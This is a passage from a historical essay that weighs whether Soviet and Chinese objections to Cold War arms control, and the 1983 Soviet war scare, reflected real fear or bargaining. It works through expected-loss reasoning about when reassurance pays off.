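| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | Two or three |
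| Early 1963 | At least seven | Two or three |
| April 1963 | Reportedly 30 over seven years, or just over four a year | Two or three, with a hint that Khrushchev might withdraw the offer |
| July 1963 | The negotiators turn to a ban that needs no inspections | None |

The April figure comes from *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report of the time in Papers Past. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five visits if the two sides could agree on how inspectors would work.

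Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspection in a letter of 19 December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. He believed, or said he believed, that he was accepting an American offer. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had discussed the number of inspections with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter, and the Soviet side reported that Dean would settle for two to four. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, and that he was not sure he fully understood why inspection was so difficult for Khrushchev.

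ACDA's *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an official history by the American arms control agency, describes Khrushchev's offer of two or three inspections a year as a political concession. He still maintained that instruments outside the Soviet Union were enough to detect cheating. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, he thought more than three inspections a year would amount to spying.

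It is hard to see why a fourth visit would be espionage if the third was not. A government afraid of spies would care more about who the inspectors were, where they could go and what equipment they carried than about how many times they came. Haggling over the number looks more like bargaining, or like a leader defending a figure he had already had trouble persuading his colleagues to accept. Khrushchev gave the second explanation to the American editor Norman Cousins in April 1963, complaining that he had talked his ministers into three inspections and the Americans had then made him look foolish. But he had reason to tell this to a visitor who would repeat it to Kennedy.

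The two sides briefly discussed an arrangement without human inspectors. In September 1962 Soviet and American scientists endorsed sealed automatic seismic stations, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he found this encouraging. A leader who feared foreigners on Soviet soil would have welcomed the stations, but so would one who meant to cheat if, as Kennedy's science adviser thought, the stations could not replace visits. Kennedy refused to rely on them and said that two or three would be far too few. Khrushchev's interest therefore counts against the idea that he objected purely to win a concession, but it does little to show whether he feared exposure or wanted to evade the ban.

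Khrushchev later explained that inspectors would have discovered Soviet weakness. Memoirs are a poor source for what a man thought several years earlier, but Edward Crankshaw, who wrote the preface to the second volume, argued that their chief value lay in the state of mind they revealed rather than in their facts. Time's *Khrushchev's Last Testament* published his remarks with extracts from the book. The admission is also embarrassing, which makes it more believable. If it is true, Khrushchev was afraid of inspection, and talking about spies let him express that fear publicly without admitting weakness. Swedish or Indian inspectors would have answered his complaint about Western spies, but they would have seen the same empty missile sites.

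If Khrushchev was hiding weakness, as the memoir says, he should have minded inspectors less once the Americans knew about it. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles, and in October the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, announced American superiority in a speech. Within weeks Soviet negotiators hardened their position and refused all inspections. The Berlin crisis and the new round of nuclear tests may have caused this. A government whose weakness has just become public may also not feel any safer. Khrushchev's concession a year later fits the prediction better, though it came after the Cuban missile crisis, which gave both leaders a new reason to settle.

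Soviet objections also continued after the gap closed. The Soviet Union drew roughly level in strategic missiles around 1970, but the arms agreements of that decade relied mainly on satellites for verification, and Moscow kept resisting routine inspection for about fifteen years. Khrushchev's explanation may be true of him but not of his successors. Secrecy suited the Soviet army and the defence ministries whether the country was weak or strong, because it also kept Soviet civilians from questioning them.

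The Soviet position changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. In September 1986, at a conference of 35 countries in Stockholm, the Soviet Union agreed to let other states inspect military activities on its territory at short notice, without a right to refuse. Each country had to accept up to three inspections a year, the same number Khrushchev had offered. The treaty that Gorbachev and Reagan signed in Washington in December 1987 went much further. It abolished both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years. American inspectors could also live for up to thirteen years outside the factory at Votkinsk that had assembled Soviet missiles.

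Moscow stopped objecting when inspection had become more intrusive than anything Kennedy had asked for. A fear of spies does not easily explain this, because more intrusive inspection should have increased that fear. Parity had removed one reason for secrecy years before, but Gorbachev was the first Soviet leader to act on that. He wanted arms cuts that the American Senate would not approve without inspection, and he was willing to overrule his own military. The simple version of the test leaves out the possibility that a leader's beliefs and priorities can change an objection when neither the clause nor the balance of power has changed.

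Another, more cynical explanation is that Gorbachev accepted inspection to take away an argument that American opponents of arms control had used for thirty years. In the summer of 1987, after Moscow had accepted inspection of any suspect site, Washington dropped its own demand for it, partly because American intelligence agencies and arms manufacturers did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. Their reluctance suggests that Soviet worries about inspectors were less peculiar than many Americans had assumed. It also shows that a government can easily call for openness when it expects a refusal.

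### Missile defence

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to find ways of destroying Soviet missiles in flight. Soviet leaders immediately accused him of trying to deprive them of the ability to retaliate after an American first strike. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. This reasoning was sound, and American analysts applied it to Soviet defences.

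Soviet officials seem to have paid Reagan's missile defence programme, SDI, much less attention in private than in public. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* (Podvig, 2017) draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the party's Central Committee on the defence industry. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development, held about twenty meetings in the third quarter of 1983, none of which dealt with anything that could be linked to Reagan's speech. SDI did not formally exist until 1984, so this doesn't prove that the alarm was false. But in 1983 the public complaint went well beyond any private study of the threat.

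The studies that followed were sceptical. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000. Soviet engineers knew some of the difficulties from their own programme to shoot down warheads with lasers, which they had closed in 1978 after it failed to perform as required. Velikhov and his colleagues also published reports for foreign and Soviet readers, and Podvig thinks it almost certain that their secret conclusions were very close to the published ones.

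Soviet defence-industry managers, by contrast, saw SDI as a chance to win money for projects they already had. In July 1985 the government approved a large package of mostly existing missile-defence and space-weapons research projects, aiming to be ready by 1995 in case deployment became necessary. Podvig argues that political leaders could not resist this pressure and were not confident that they could control where it led. They wanted to stop SDI partly to stop the Soviet copy, a motive that Soviet diplomats could hardly explain to the Americans.

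Soviet negotiators insisted on linkage, refusing to cut offensive missiles unless the Americans also limited defences. Suppose an American first strike would destroy nine-tenths of the Soviet missiles, and an American defence could stop 60 of the rest. If the Soviets started with 1,000 missiles, 100 would survive the strike and 40 would get through. If a treaty had first cut the force to 500, only 50 would survive and none would get through. So a state that took missile defence seriously would not want to make the cuts without a limit on defence.

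This argument applies only to long-range missiles. Intermediate-range missiles could reach Western Europe but not the United States, so they had little to do with a defence of American territory. At Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, Gorbachev nevertheless offered a single package that would halve strategic weapons and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe if Reagan confined SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev withdrew the whole offer. Including the intermediate-range missiles looks like leverage, because the offer appealed to European governments that might press Reagan to accept.

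According to the published notes of his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev told the officials preparing for Reykjavik that the Soviet Union could not manage a new round of the arms race and would lose it. This was a private statement of fear, but about the cost of competing rather than the danger that American lasers would work. Gorbachev may also have been exaggerating, since he was trying to get reluctant officials to accept large concessions. Podvig finds no evidence that SDI added substantially to the Soviet military burden, and the most expensive Soviet projects had begun before SDI.

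Gorbachev separated the intermediate-range missiles from the package on 28 February 1987. The Americans had not limited SDI, so he had not won the thing he said he needed. Several explanations fit:

- Linkage had stopped paying. Reagan had refused at Reykjavik and showed no sign of changing his mind, while the package was blocking a treaty that Gorbachev wanted. This is what the test predicts for leverage.
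- The fear had shrunk. On 14 October 1986, two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry to speed up work on countermeasures. They proposed decoys, missiles that burned out sooner, rotation to spread a laser's heat, and attacks on the defence's satellites. Most of this used proven technology and was relatively cheap.
- Gorbachev wanted to change foreign opinion of the Soviet Union. In Chernyaev's notes of the Politburo meeting of 26 February, he presents untying the package as a step that would impress the outside world.

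At a Moscow forum that month, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, had also argued for untying the package. He compared SDI to a Maginot line in space, an expensive defence that an attacker would get around.

Podvig favours the countermeasures as the explanation, arguing that they gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue reductions and that by the Washington summit in December the leaders had in effect dropped the issue of SDI. But the industry did not present the finished programmes to the Defence Council until July 1987, five months after Gorbachev untied the package. Some of the core projects dated from 1984 or earlier, so Soviet leaders may have known by February roughly how they would respond to SDI. Still, the timing suggests that countermeasures explain the general loss of interest in SDI better than they explain the February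 decision.

In the February decision, Gorbachev gave up the part of the linkage for which the military argument was weakest and kept the part for which it was strongest. Soviet negotiators continued to connect strategic cuts with limits on defence, at least formally, until 1989. If Gorbachev had invented the whole objection, he would have had less reason to divide it that way, though he might still have kept some of it to bargain with.

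The Soviet Union's handling of its own space weapons is further evidence that the concern was genuine. Its industry had built a test spacecraft, Skif-DM, as a step towards an orbiting laser that could attack satellites. In February 1987 officials cancelled the craft's target-release and tracking experiments. The Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment, and on 15 May a software error in the guidance system kept the craft out of orbit. By September all work on its successor had stopped. Gorbachev was giving up the kind of weapon he was asking Reagan to give up, without getting anything in return. A state that wanted only to hold back an American programme would have preferred to keep its own, although this project was years from producing a usable laser and therefore easy to give up.

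Podvig also finds no sign that Soviet leaders ever considered trading strategic forces for limits on SDI. In his account, they wanted the cuts for their own sake and were prepared to postpone them until Washington reconsidered. This is hard to reconcile with the bargain Gorbachev offered at Reykjavik, unless he thought the cuts were in the Soviet interest anyway, in which case they were not a concession. On balance, the evidence suggests that Soviet leaders were really worried about an arms race that neither government could stop. They presented this as a worry about a missile shield, which their own scientists did not expect to work for many years, and used it as leverage until doing so began to stand in the way of a treaty.

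### China and the test ban

Beijing had called the 1963 treaty a fraud that preserved a nuclear monopoly. American records that came out decades later describe Washington's aim more plainly than any of the Chinese broadcasts did. On 22 January 1963 Kennedy told the National Security Council that "our primary purpose" in the negotiations was "to halt or delay the development of an atomic capability by the Chinese Communists", according to minutes quoted in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000). He added that a treaty without China would not mean very much.

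Kennedy's private words need the same scrutiny as Stalin's. Some of the officials who advised him opposed a test ban, and presenting it as a weapon against China was a good way to win them over. But he also pursued other ways of stopping China's nuclear programme. In July he instructed Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action against it. On 31 July, the day Beijing published its statement against the treaty, the Pentagon secretly asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack on Chinese nuclear sites. In September Kennedy discussed with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, whether aircraft could land 300 to 500 commandos near the installation at Baotou, though he doubted that the planes would get through.

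Chinese foreign minister Chen Yi's warning that Washington might give India nuclear weapons had some basis too. In September 1961 George McGhee, who headed the State Department's planning staff, proposed encouraging India, and perhaps helping it, to test a bomb before China did. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, blocked even a cautious first inquiry, so the idea did not become American policy.

Beijing had reason to be suspicious even without seeing these papers. From August 1962 Moscow responded favourably to American proposals for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Beijing protested bitterly. At a press conference on 1 August 1963, Kennedy said of the prospect of a nuclear China, "We would like to take some steps now which would lessen that prospect." That autumn the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the president and his inner circle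 had agreed in principle that China must not become a nuclear power. Given how much was in the open, Chinese leaders probably believed their own charge.

The accuracy of the charge therefore makes it only somewhat more likely that it was sincere, since Zhou's view of imperialism would probably have led him to the same conclusion if Kennedy had never mentioned China. Accuracy also does not show that fear caused the refusal. The later history is more useful for judging that.

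China never joined the 1963 treaty, and after its first explosion it held 22 more atmospheric tests up to 1980. It acceded to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, a few weeks after its last test. Its objection to a monopoly faded as the gap narrowed, as the test predicts for a state that had feared permanent inferiority. By 1996 China had carried out about 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so China seems to have wanted an arsenal good enough to deter an attack rather than one equal to the American arsenal. A State Department study of October 1963, quoted by the National Security Archive, had already found that a bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent.

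Self-interest would also explain this history. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and China is one of them. By 1992 China benefited from the monopoly it had denounced. Any country, whether frightened, ambitious or merely prudent, would prefer to stay outside such an agreement while developing the weapon and to join once it has finished.

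France is a useful comparison because it was an American ally and Washington was not planning to bomb its laboratories. Kennedy offered to explore alternatives that might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary. President Charles de Gaulle refused because he expected any help to come with conditions on how France could use its weapons, which he considered incompatible with sovereignty. France stayed out of the 1963 treaty, held about 50 atmospheric tests, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the comprehensive ban in 1996. If an ally with no reason to fear containment followed almost the same path as China, then China's path is weak evidence that it acted out of such fear.

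Chinese fear may still have affected how quickly the programme moved or how firmly Beijing refused, but the dates of its signatures can't show this. It would have been a better test if Washington had changed its offer before October 1964. The Joint Chiefs' study of April 1963 mentioned inducements including more trade, food aid and membership of international organisations. These were all side benefits that would not have eased a fear of nuclear attack or permanent inferiority. Reassurance would have meant something like a promise not to attack Chinese nuclear sites, but the Pentagon was then drawing up plans to attack them.

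## How did American analysts judge Soviet fear in 1983 and 1984, and were they right?

In 1984 American intelligence analysts had to judge whether Soviet alarm was genuine, and six years later a presidential board with access to secret files reviewed their judgment. Soviet leaders said they feared a surprise nuclear attack, not a restraint proposal, so the episode can't show how often containment charges are sincere. The method still carries over, because the analysts had to choose among nearly the same explanations as someone judging a containment charge, using speeches, secret orders and expensive precautions as evidence.

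### Warnings, orders and an air alert

Fischer's *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations*, an article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, traces the alarm to a closed KGB conference in May 1981. There the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, said that nuclear war, possibly through an American surprise attack, was more likely than at any other time in the Cold War. Andropov ordered a permanent watch for signs of American war preparations, called RYAN from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. In February 1983 Moscow told its stations abroad that the task had become urgent, because American Pershing II missiles were due in West Germany that year and could reach their targets in under ten minutes.

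Soviet fear of attack was also a fear of falling behind the United States. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), KGB analysts assumed that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. Their computer model scored Soviet power against a fixed American score of 100. They considered 60 safe and 40 critical, and by 1984 the Soviet score had dropped to 45. The Board could not establish how far the model influenced the Politburo.

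Some of what Moscow told the London station to watch was absurd, including banks, slaughterhouses and post offices, and it praised the station for a report on a local campaign for blood donors. Most of the London officers were sceptical but sent what they could find, and some suspected that their own alarmist reports were feeding Moscow's fears. The orders are therefore evidence of what headquarters worried about, but we can learn little from the reports.

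In 1983 the alarm became public. On 27 March, four days after Reagan announced his missile defence programme, Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, accused the United States of preparing a first strike. According to Fischer, he was the first Soviet leader since 1953 to tell the Soviet people that the world was on the verge of nuclear war. In September Andropov said that recent events had dispelled any illusions about the Reagan administration. Soviet radio and television warned several times a day of an American attack, and the authorities put up signs to air raid shelters.

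NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, from 7 to 11 November. The 1983 exercise tested new procedures, and its opening messages moved NATO's forces, on paper, from normal readiness to a general alert. The Board found that the Soviet air force had grounded all but its intelligence flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Soviet units also moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the forces that would use them. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and the KGB asked its stations in Western Europe about the readiness of American bases.

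On 5 November, Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, read that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany were being armed and held at thirty minutes' notice. He advised his commander to watch and wait. He later calculated that at least 108 aircraft would have been involved if the order applied to every regiment. He learned only in December that units in Poland had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons, and he wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised had he known this in November. His account appears in an *Editorial Note* to a 2021 volume of *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's documentary history.

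### Why analysts called it propaganda

On 30 December 1983 CIA analysts concluded that Moscow was exaggerating the danger of war to stop the missile deployments, divide NATO and push Washington towards a softer policy (paper published in Jones 2013, *The 1983 War Scare*). They did accept that Soviet leaders feared how the strategic balance might shift in five to ten years. Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, wrote in January 1984 that Soviet leaders were "very nervous" about this prospect but not about an early clash. American officials therefore largely accepted that Moscow feared lasting inferiority, the fear behind a containment charge, but dismissed its talk of imminent war.

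The British were more worried. Their best source was Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who secretly worked for them. When the British ambassador raised the matter at the State Department, the official who briefed the under secretary gave a sceptical account meant to "discourage the British". Some Americans treated the British warning as bargaining rhetoric too, suspecting that the Foreign Office wanted an excuse to make Reagan tone down his speeches and delay the missiles.

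In May 1984 the intelligence agencies issued a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement on an urgent question, written mainly by Fritz Ermarth, the national intelligence officer for the Soviet Union. The analysts strongly believed that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States". An August estimate on Soviet policy repeated the sentence almost word for word.

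The analysts argued mainly that a government expecting an attack would have alerted all its forces, whereas Moscow had alerted only selected air units. The Board objected that they never specified what a careful defensive precaution would look like. A frightened government might limit its alert to avoid provoking the attack it feared. The analysts also tended to assume that a unit was at normal readiness if they had no information about it. Nobody raised a warning about the Soviet air force's halt in flying until it had lasted nearly a week, partly because it overlapped with the 7 November holiday.

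The Soviet alert was not force-wide. Suppose a frightened government would order such a limited alert with probability 0.5, and an unfrightened one would do so in response to a routine exercise with probability 0.15. The alert is then about 3.3 times as probable under fear. If the probability for an unfrightened government is 0.4, the ratio is only 1.25. The strength of the evidence for fear therefore depends on how unusual the reaction was. The analysts of May 1984 called it "somewhat greater than usual", but the Board said it included measures previously seen only in real crises.

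The analysts also argued that each Soviet action had a sufficient military or political purpose of its own. Even if that was true of every action, the actions could together be evidence of fear. If five independent actions were each 1.5 times as probable under fear as without it, all five together would be about 7.6 times as probable under fear. But if the actions came from a single programme to improve readiness, which the army may have wanted for other reasons, counting them as five separate pieces of evidence would repeat the mistake of treating Novikov and Molotov as two witnesses.

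The analysts also gave some weight to private diplomacy, reporting that Soviet officials had shown no fear of an attack in confidential exchanges over the previous six months. Jones disputes this, citing Andropov's warning to Averell Harriman, who negotiated the 1963 treaty, that the administration might be approaching a "dangerous 'red line'". But Harriman met Andropov in June 1983, well outside those six months. Two sources told Matlock that Soviet officials were obsessed by fear of war, which is more relevant but second-hand evidence. In any case, a frightened government may hide its fear from its adversary, as Khrushchev kept quiet about what inspectors would find.

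The analysts' weakest argument was their suggestion that the KGB's orders arose because Soviet propaganda had "reverberated" through the security services. Andropov gave the first orders in 1981, about two years before the public campaign peaked. In July 1985 another group of American analysts doubted that Moscow had meant its secret directives to reach Western intelligence. If they were right, the directives were not written to impress foreigners, though officials may still have used them to impress one another.

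The May estimate acknowledged that analysts lacked good information about the mood of the Soviet leadership and the workings of the Politburo, and that they had not been able to study how Moscow interpreted NATO exercises. Deep in the text, it even allowed that the warnings could conceivably reflect a real worry about an attack in the near future. Its main conclusion was still worded confidently.

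### Casey's memorandum and the word "preposterous"

On 19 June 1984 William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent Reagan a memorandum with evidence to the contrary. His warning staff had looked at a longer period and found what he called "a rather stunning array of indicators". The Soviet army had stopped lending trucks and soldiers for the harvest. The government had converted tractor plants to tank production and extended some soldiers' service. Casey distinguished these measures from bluster because they weakened the economy and angered consumers and troops. He thought they therefore gave Soviet expressions of concern "a dimension of genuineness" that intelligence reports often missed.

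This is the reasoning behind costly signals. It works well against the explanation that Moscow was only trying to frighten Western voters, since it could have attempted that with a speech, without taking soldiers away from the harvest. It does less to separate fear from ambition, and Casey himself presented the indicators as signs of increasing aggressiveness. Nor does it rule out a power struggle, because the ministers who gained influence would not have borne the burden themselves. A memorandum written for Casey's successor in 1989 suggested that Andropov had promised the army more resources in return for supporting his rise, and that the KGB had manipulated perceptions of the threat to help him.

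Some of the secret military measures are better evidence of fear. Before 1980 the Soviet navy required missile submarines on duty to be able to fire within four hours. Sometime between 1982 and 1985 it cut this to twenty minutes. A secret change would do nothing to mobilise a West European peace movement, and naval officers complained that some of the related targets strained their maintenance crews. The shorter deadline fits a military that worried about surprise attack, although faster firing would also have been useful to a country planning to attack.

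Reagan found the memorandum "really scary". His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, was less convinced. He wondered whether Moscow was trying to split NATO over missile defence, and asked why it had not raised its fears through diplomatic channels. He also found it hard to believe that Soviet leaders could fear an American nuclear strike, because he knew the idea was, in the Board's word, "preposterous". He was judging whether the fear was accurate, when the question was whether Soviet leaders held it.

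Fischer thinks the same failure of imagination affected most observers, who could not imagine the United States launching an unprovoked attack and so did not believe anyone else could. From February 1981, in a secret campaign to unsettle Moscow, American bombers flew over the North Pole and fighters probed the edges of Soviet airspace, turning back at the last minute. American warships practised attacks close to Soviet bases. Few people knew about the probes, and the intelligence agencies were not among them, so analysts judged whether the Soviet reaction was excessive without knowing everything that had provoked it. Fischer's only evidence that the flights prompted Andropov's order is the timing, since they began about three months before it.

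The day after Casey sent his memorandum, Ermarth and a colleague, David McManis, drafted talking points for him. They proposed that he tell other officials he had not meant to suggest an immediate danger, and that the May estimate remained the agency's best judgement.

### The review of 1990

In January 1989, as he was retiring as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Perroots wrote to several officials and to the Board, a panel that advises the president on intelligence, to say that nobody had dealt properly with the events of 1983. The Board spent a year on its review, reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, and reported on 15 February 1990. The government declassified most of the report in 2015, after a long campaign by the National Security Archive.

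The Board set out three scenarios:

- Soviet leaders had not changed their thinking, and were using propaganda and deception to slow the American military build-up, stop the new missiles and isolate the United States from its allies.
- A power struggle in the Kremlin, and the need to excuse a poor economy, made it useful to exaggerate the American threat whatever the leaders believed.
- Soviet leaders did believe that the United States was seeking decisive superiority, possibly in order to strike first.

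These correspond roughly to leverage, a home audience and sincere fear. The Board concluded that at least some Soviet leaders were sincerely afraid, and that the 1984 estimates given to Reagan had understated the danger. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets. But it said the depth of their concern was "difficult to gauge", because American intelligence had found no large-scale preparations for war, and it offered its account as a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence.

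Its members also accepted that a reasonable analyst in 1984 might have thought propaganda or a power struggle more likely. Some of their confidence came from information that reached Washington later, including Gordievsky's full debriefing in 1985 and further reporting on the computer model in 1987. Their main complaint was that the analysts had pushed towards a single conclusion, explained away the facts that did not fit, and never told the president what would follow if they were wrong.

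The Board therefore proposed what it called comparative risk assessment, in which analysts would give each scenario a rough probability, such as "two to one", and separately estimate the danger of rejecting it if it was correct. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) treats the report as the strongest evidence that the scare was real. The report is the most thorough American study of the episode, but the Board had American files and British witnesses, not the minutes of the Politburo, so its proposal about method is sounder than any verdict it could reach on Soviet beliefs.

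### Weighing the two mistakes

The Board gave no figures for the harm from each mistake, but made-up numbers can illustrate its rule. Suppose that dismissing a real fear brings the leading state a loss of 10, because the frightened rival might arm faster or strike by mistake. Reassuring a bluffer brings a loss of 2, in small concessions and lost face. Correct choices bring no loss. If the probability of real fear is p, the expected loss is 10p for dismissal and 2(1 − p) for reassurance.

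| Probability that the fear is real | Expected cost of dismissing it | Expected cost of reassuring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.90 | Dismiss |
| 1/6 | 1.67 | 1.67 | Either |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.60 | Reassure |
| 0.40 | 4.00 | 1.20 | Reassure |

The two are equal when 10p = 2 − 2p, which makes p one in six. Above that, reassurance is the better choice. An analyst in 1984 who saw only a 20 per cent chance that the fear was real could have called propaganda the most likely explanation and still recommended reassurance. Her judgment would have been no less accurate than the estimate, and more useful to the president.

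Reassurance may not work, because a frightened rival may distrust it. If it removes only half the danger, reassuring a frightened state still leaves a loss of 5. Reassurance is then better only if 5p + 2(1 − p) is less than 10p, so p must be above 2/7, or about 0.29.

Conceding to a bluffer would be the worse mistake if a frightened rival could do little harm and the reassurance gave away something the leading state could not easily recover. If dismissing a real fear did 2 units of harm and conceding to a bluffer did 10, reassurance would be justified only when the chance that the fear was real exceeded five in six, rather than one in six. A proposal to cancel the Pershing and cruise missile deployments in 1983 would have been closer to this case. NATO had decided on the missiles partly to counter Soviet SS-20s, and under the propaganda explanation, stopping the deployment was exactly what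 Moscow wanted. Dismissing Soviet fear still risked nuclear war, so officials could reasonably have disagreed about the threshold.

The Board argued that wrongly crediting Soviet leaders with fear was unlikely to have increased the risk of war. That is probably true, but the Board did not count what those leaders might have gained if they were bluffing. The rule can also be abused. If dismissing a real fear would do 1,000 units of harm, because it might lead to a nuclear exchange, and reassuring a bluffer would do 2, then reassurance is the better choice whenever the probability that the fear is real exceeds about 0.2 per cent. A rival who knew this could win concessions by claiming to fear something terrible enough.

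Analysts can limit that danger by weighing the drawbacks of each possible response separately. Perroots had suggested moving Able Archer away from the Soviet holiday in November, because the overlap made warning signs hard to read. If the move did only 0.1 units of harm and would prevent a loss of 10 if the Soviet fear was real, it would be worth making at any probability of real fear above 1 per cent. It would also have been worth almost nothing to a government trying to stop the missiles, so a bluffer would have had little reason to seek it.

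The response also has to be reassuring, and knowing that a rival is afraid does not tell an officer whether to arm his aircraft or hold still. If Perroots had believed in November that Soviet units were preparing to use nuclear weapons, he might have recommended raising the American alert. Soviet officers would then have seen American readiness rise during the exercise they distrusted. The Board praised the American officers for acting correctly "out of instinct".

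Reagan seems to have chosen a low-risk response, reassurance and talks, without settling whether Soviet fear was real. A week after Able Archer he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them nobody intended to attack them. On 14 June 1984, five days before Casey's memorandum, he wrote that "maybe they are scared of us" and that he wanted to explore this with them face to face. He still believed, "with some good reason", that they were plotting against the United States.

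McFarlane remembered it differently. In 1988 he told an interviewer that Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid, which Americans should not let bother them, or pretending to be afraid, which was all the more reason to ignore them. On this account, Reagan had long planned to build up American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second, and the scare did not change his policy. But The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* lists McFarlane among the officials who later said that the possibility of real Soviet fear had helped persuade Reagan to pursue diplomacy. The diary is better evidence because it was written at the time, though Reagan could have both planned the return to diplomacy and worried about Soviet fear.

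### The case that there was no scare

Ermarth never accepted the Board's criticism. He argued that the CIA knew Soviet military procedures well enough to distinguish real preparations from noise, that hindsight makes it easy to blame the analysts of 1984, and that claims of a near-war are greatly exaggerated. His position is defensible on a narrow point, because the main sentence of his estimate concerned an *imminent* conflict, and no Soviet document that the Board cited shows the leadership expecting an attack on a particular day.

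Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis at the time, came to regard the downgrading of Soviet fears as a major intelligence failure, but he disagrees with Ermarth less than this suggests. "I don't think the Soviets were crying wolf," the National Security Archive quotes him as saying. He adds that they may not have thought a NATO attack was imminent in November 1983, but that they did believe the situation was very dangerous. Both men could be right if the estimate was correct about the exercise and wrong to describe the wider alarm as propaganda.

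The historians Simon Miles and Vojtech Mastny go further and reject the popular story that Soviet leaders mistook Able Archer for the cover of a real attack and considered striking first. They looked for panic in the archives of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, and found little sign of it. This is a serious objection because East German, Polish and Czechoslovak forces would have been in the front line, and it would have been difficult for Moscow to prepare for war within days without leaving some trace in its allies' files.

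Moscow could leave its Warsaw Pact allies out, because in August 1981 Brezhnev had gotten their leaders to sign a secret agreement that let the Soviet Union commit the alliance's forces to war without consulting them. The alert that American intelligence detected in November 1983 was also in Soviet air units. If a real scare had an even chance of leaving a clear trace in the allies' archives, the lack of one would halve the odds that the scare occurred. That reduction applies mainly to the claim about Able Archer. The allies did hear about the general danger. Andropov lobbied the Czechoslovak intelligence service in 1981, and Czechoslovakia's interior minister then told its Politburo that a surprise American attack would come sooner or later.

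Gordievsky, often treated as the chief witness for Soviet fear, gave mixed testimony. By Perroots's account, he never believed in the threat and thought the KGB's obsession might be an internal political ploy, which would put him closer to the Board's second scenario. He also knew nothing about the air alert, so no known witness connects it to the orders. The two pieces of evidence are independent, since evidence of the alert came from American intercepts and evidence of the orders came from Gordievsky in London.

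In 2021 the State Department's historians judged the matter unsettled. They wrote in their *Editorial Note* that the Soviet military had certainly reacted differently from previous years, but that the reason "remains unclear" on the available evidence. *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2021), a response to the newly released papers, argued that other sources contradict Perroots and Gordievsky, and cited McFarlane's 1988 recollections. Those recollections are weak evidence about Soviet fear, because McFarlane was describing what Reagan thought of the Soviet alarm, and neither man had special knowledge of what the Soviet leaders believed.

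Later Soviet conduct is another test of whether the fear was real, but it fits either explanation. The American missiles arrived in late 1983 and stayed, yet the alarm faded during 1984. By the middle of the year KGB officers thought the orders about surprise attack had become routine, and in November the Soviet government agreed to return to arms talks without the missile withdrawal Andropov had demanded. A government that had used the alarm to bargain would have behaved this way once its campaign had failed, but so would a frightened one that had expected an attack for two years and seen none. The Board listed both as possible reasons for the change.

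The Soviet Union kept taking secret precautions against a surprise attack after its public campaign against the missiles had failed. In 1985 it moved a reserve command post beyond the range of the Pershing missiles, and in 1986 and 1987 its strategic rocket forces held five exercises to test how mobile missiles would respond to an American surprise attack. In 1989, under Gorbachev, the KGB still ranked the watch for a surprise attack third among its foreign intelligence priorities. Habit probably explains some of this, since armies and intelligence services rarely abandon a task quickly. But a government that had only been pretending to be afraid would have had little reason to continue these measures once the campaign was over. They are good evidence that some Soviet officials had feared a surprise attack, but weak evidence that anyone in Moscow expected one in the second week of November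 1983.

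## Which evidence deserves the most weight, and can intentions be known at all?

The American analysts who judged Soviet fear in 1984 had speeches, secret orders, an air alert and confidential talks as evidence, but no agreed way of deciding which should count most. The best data on what officials respond to come from an earlier crisis over Berlin.

### What moved Washington over Berlin

In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the United States, Britain and France six months to accept a new status for West Berlin that would have ended their military presence there. The dispute lasted until 1963, and Soviet officials pressed their case in speeches, in private talks with Western diplomats and through actions on the ground. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) uses more than 18,000 declassified documents to compare how these channels affected the White House's view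 of Soviet resolve.

| What they measured | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Private Soviet statements | State Department documents |
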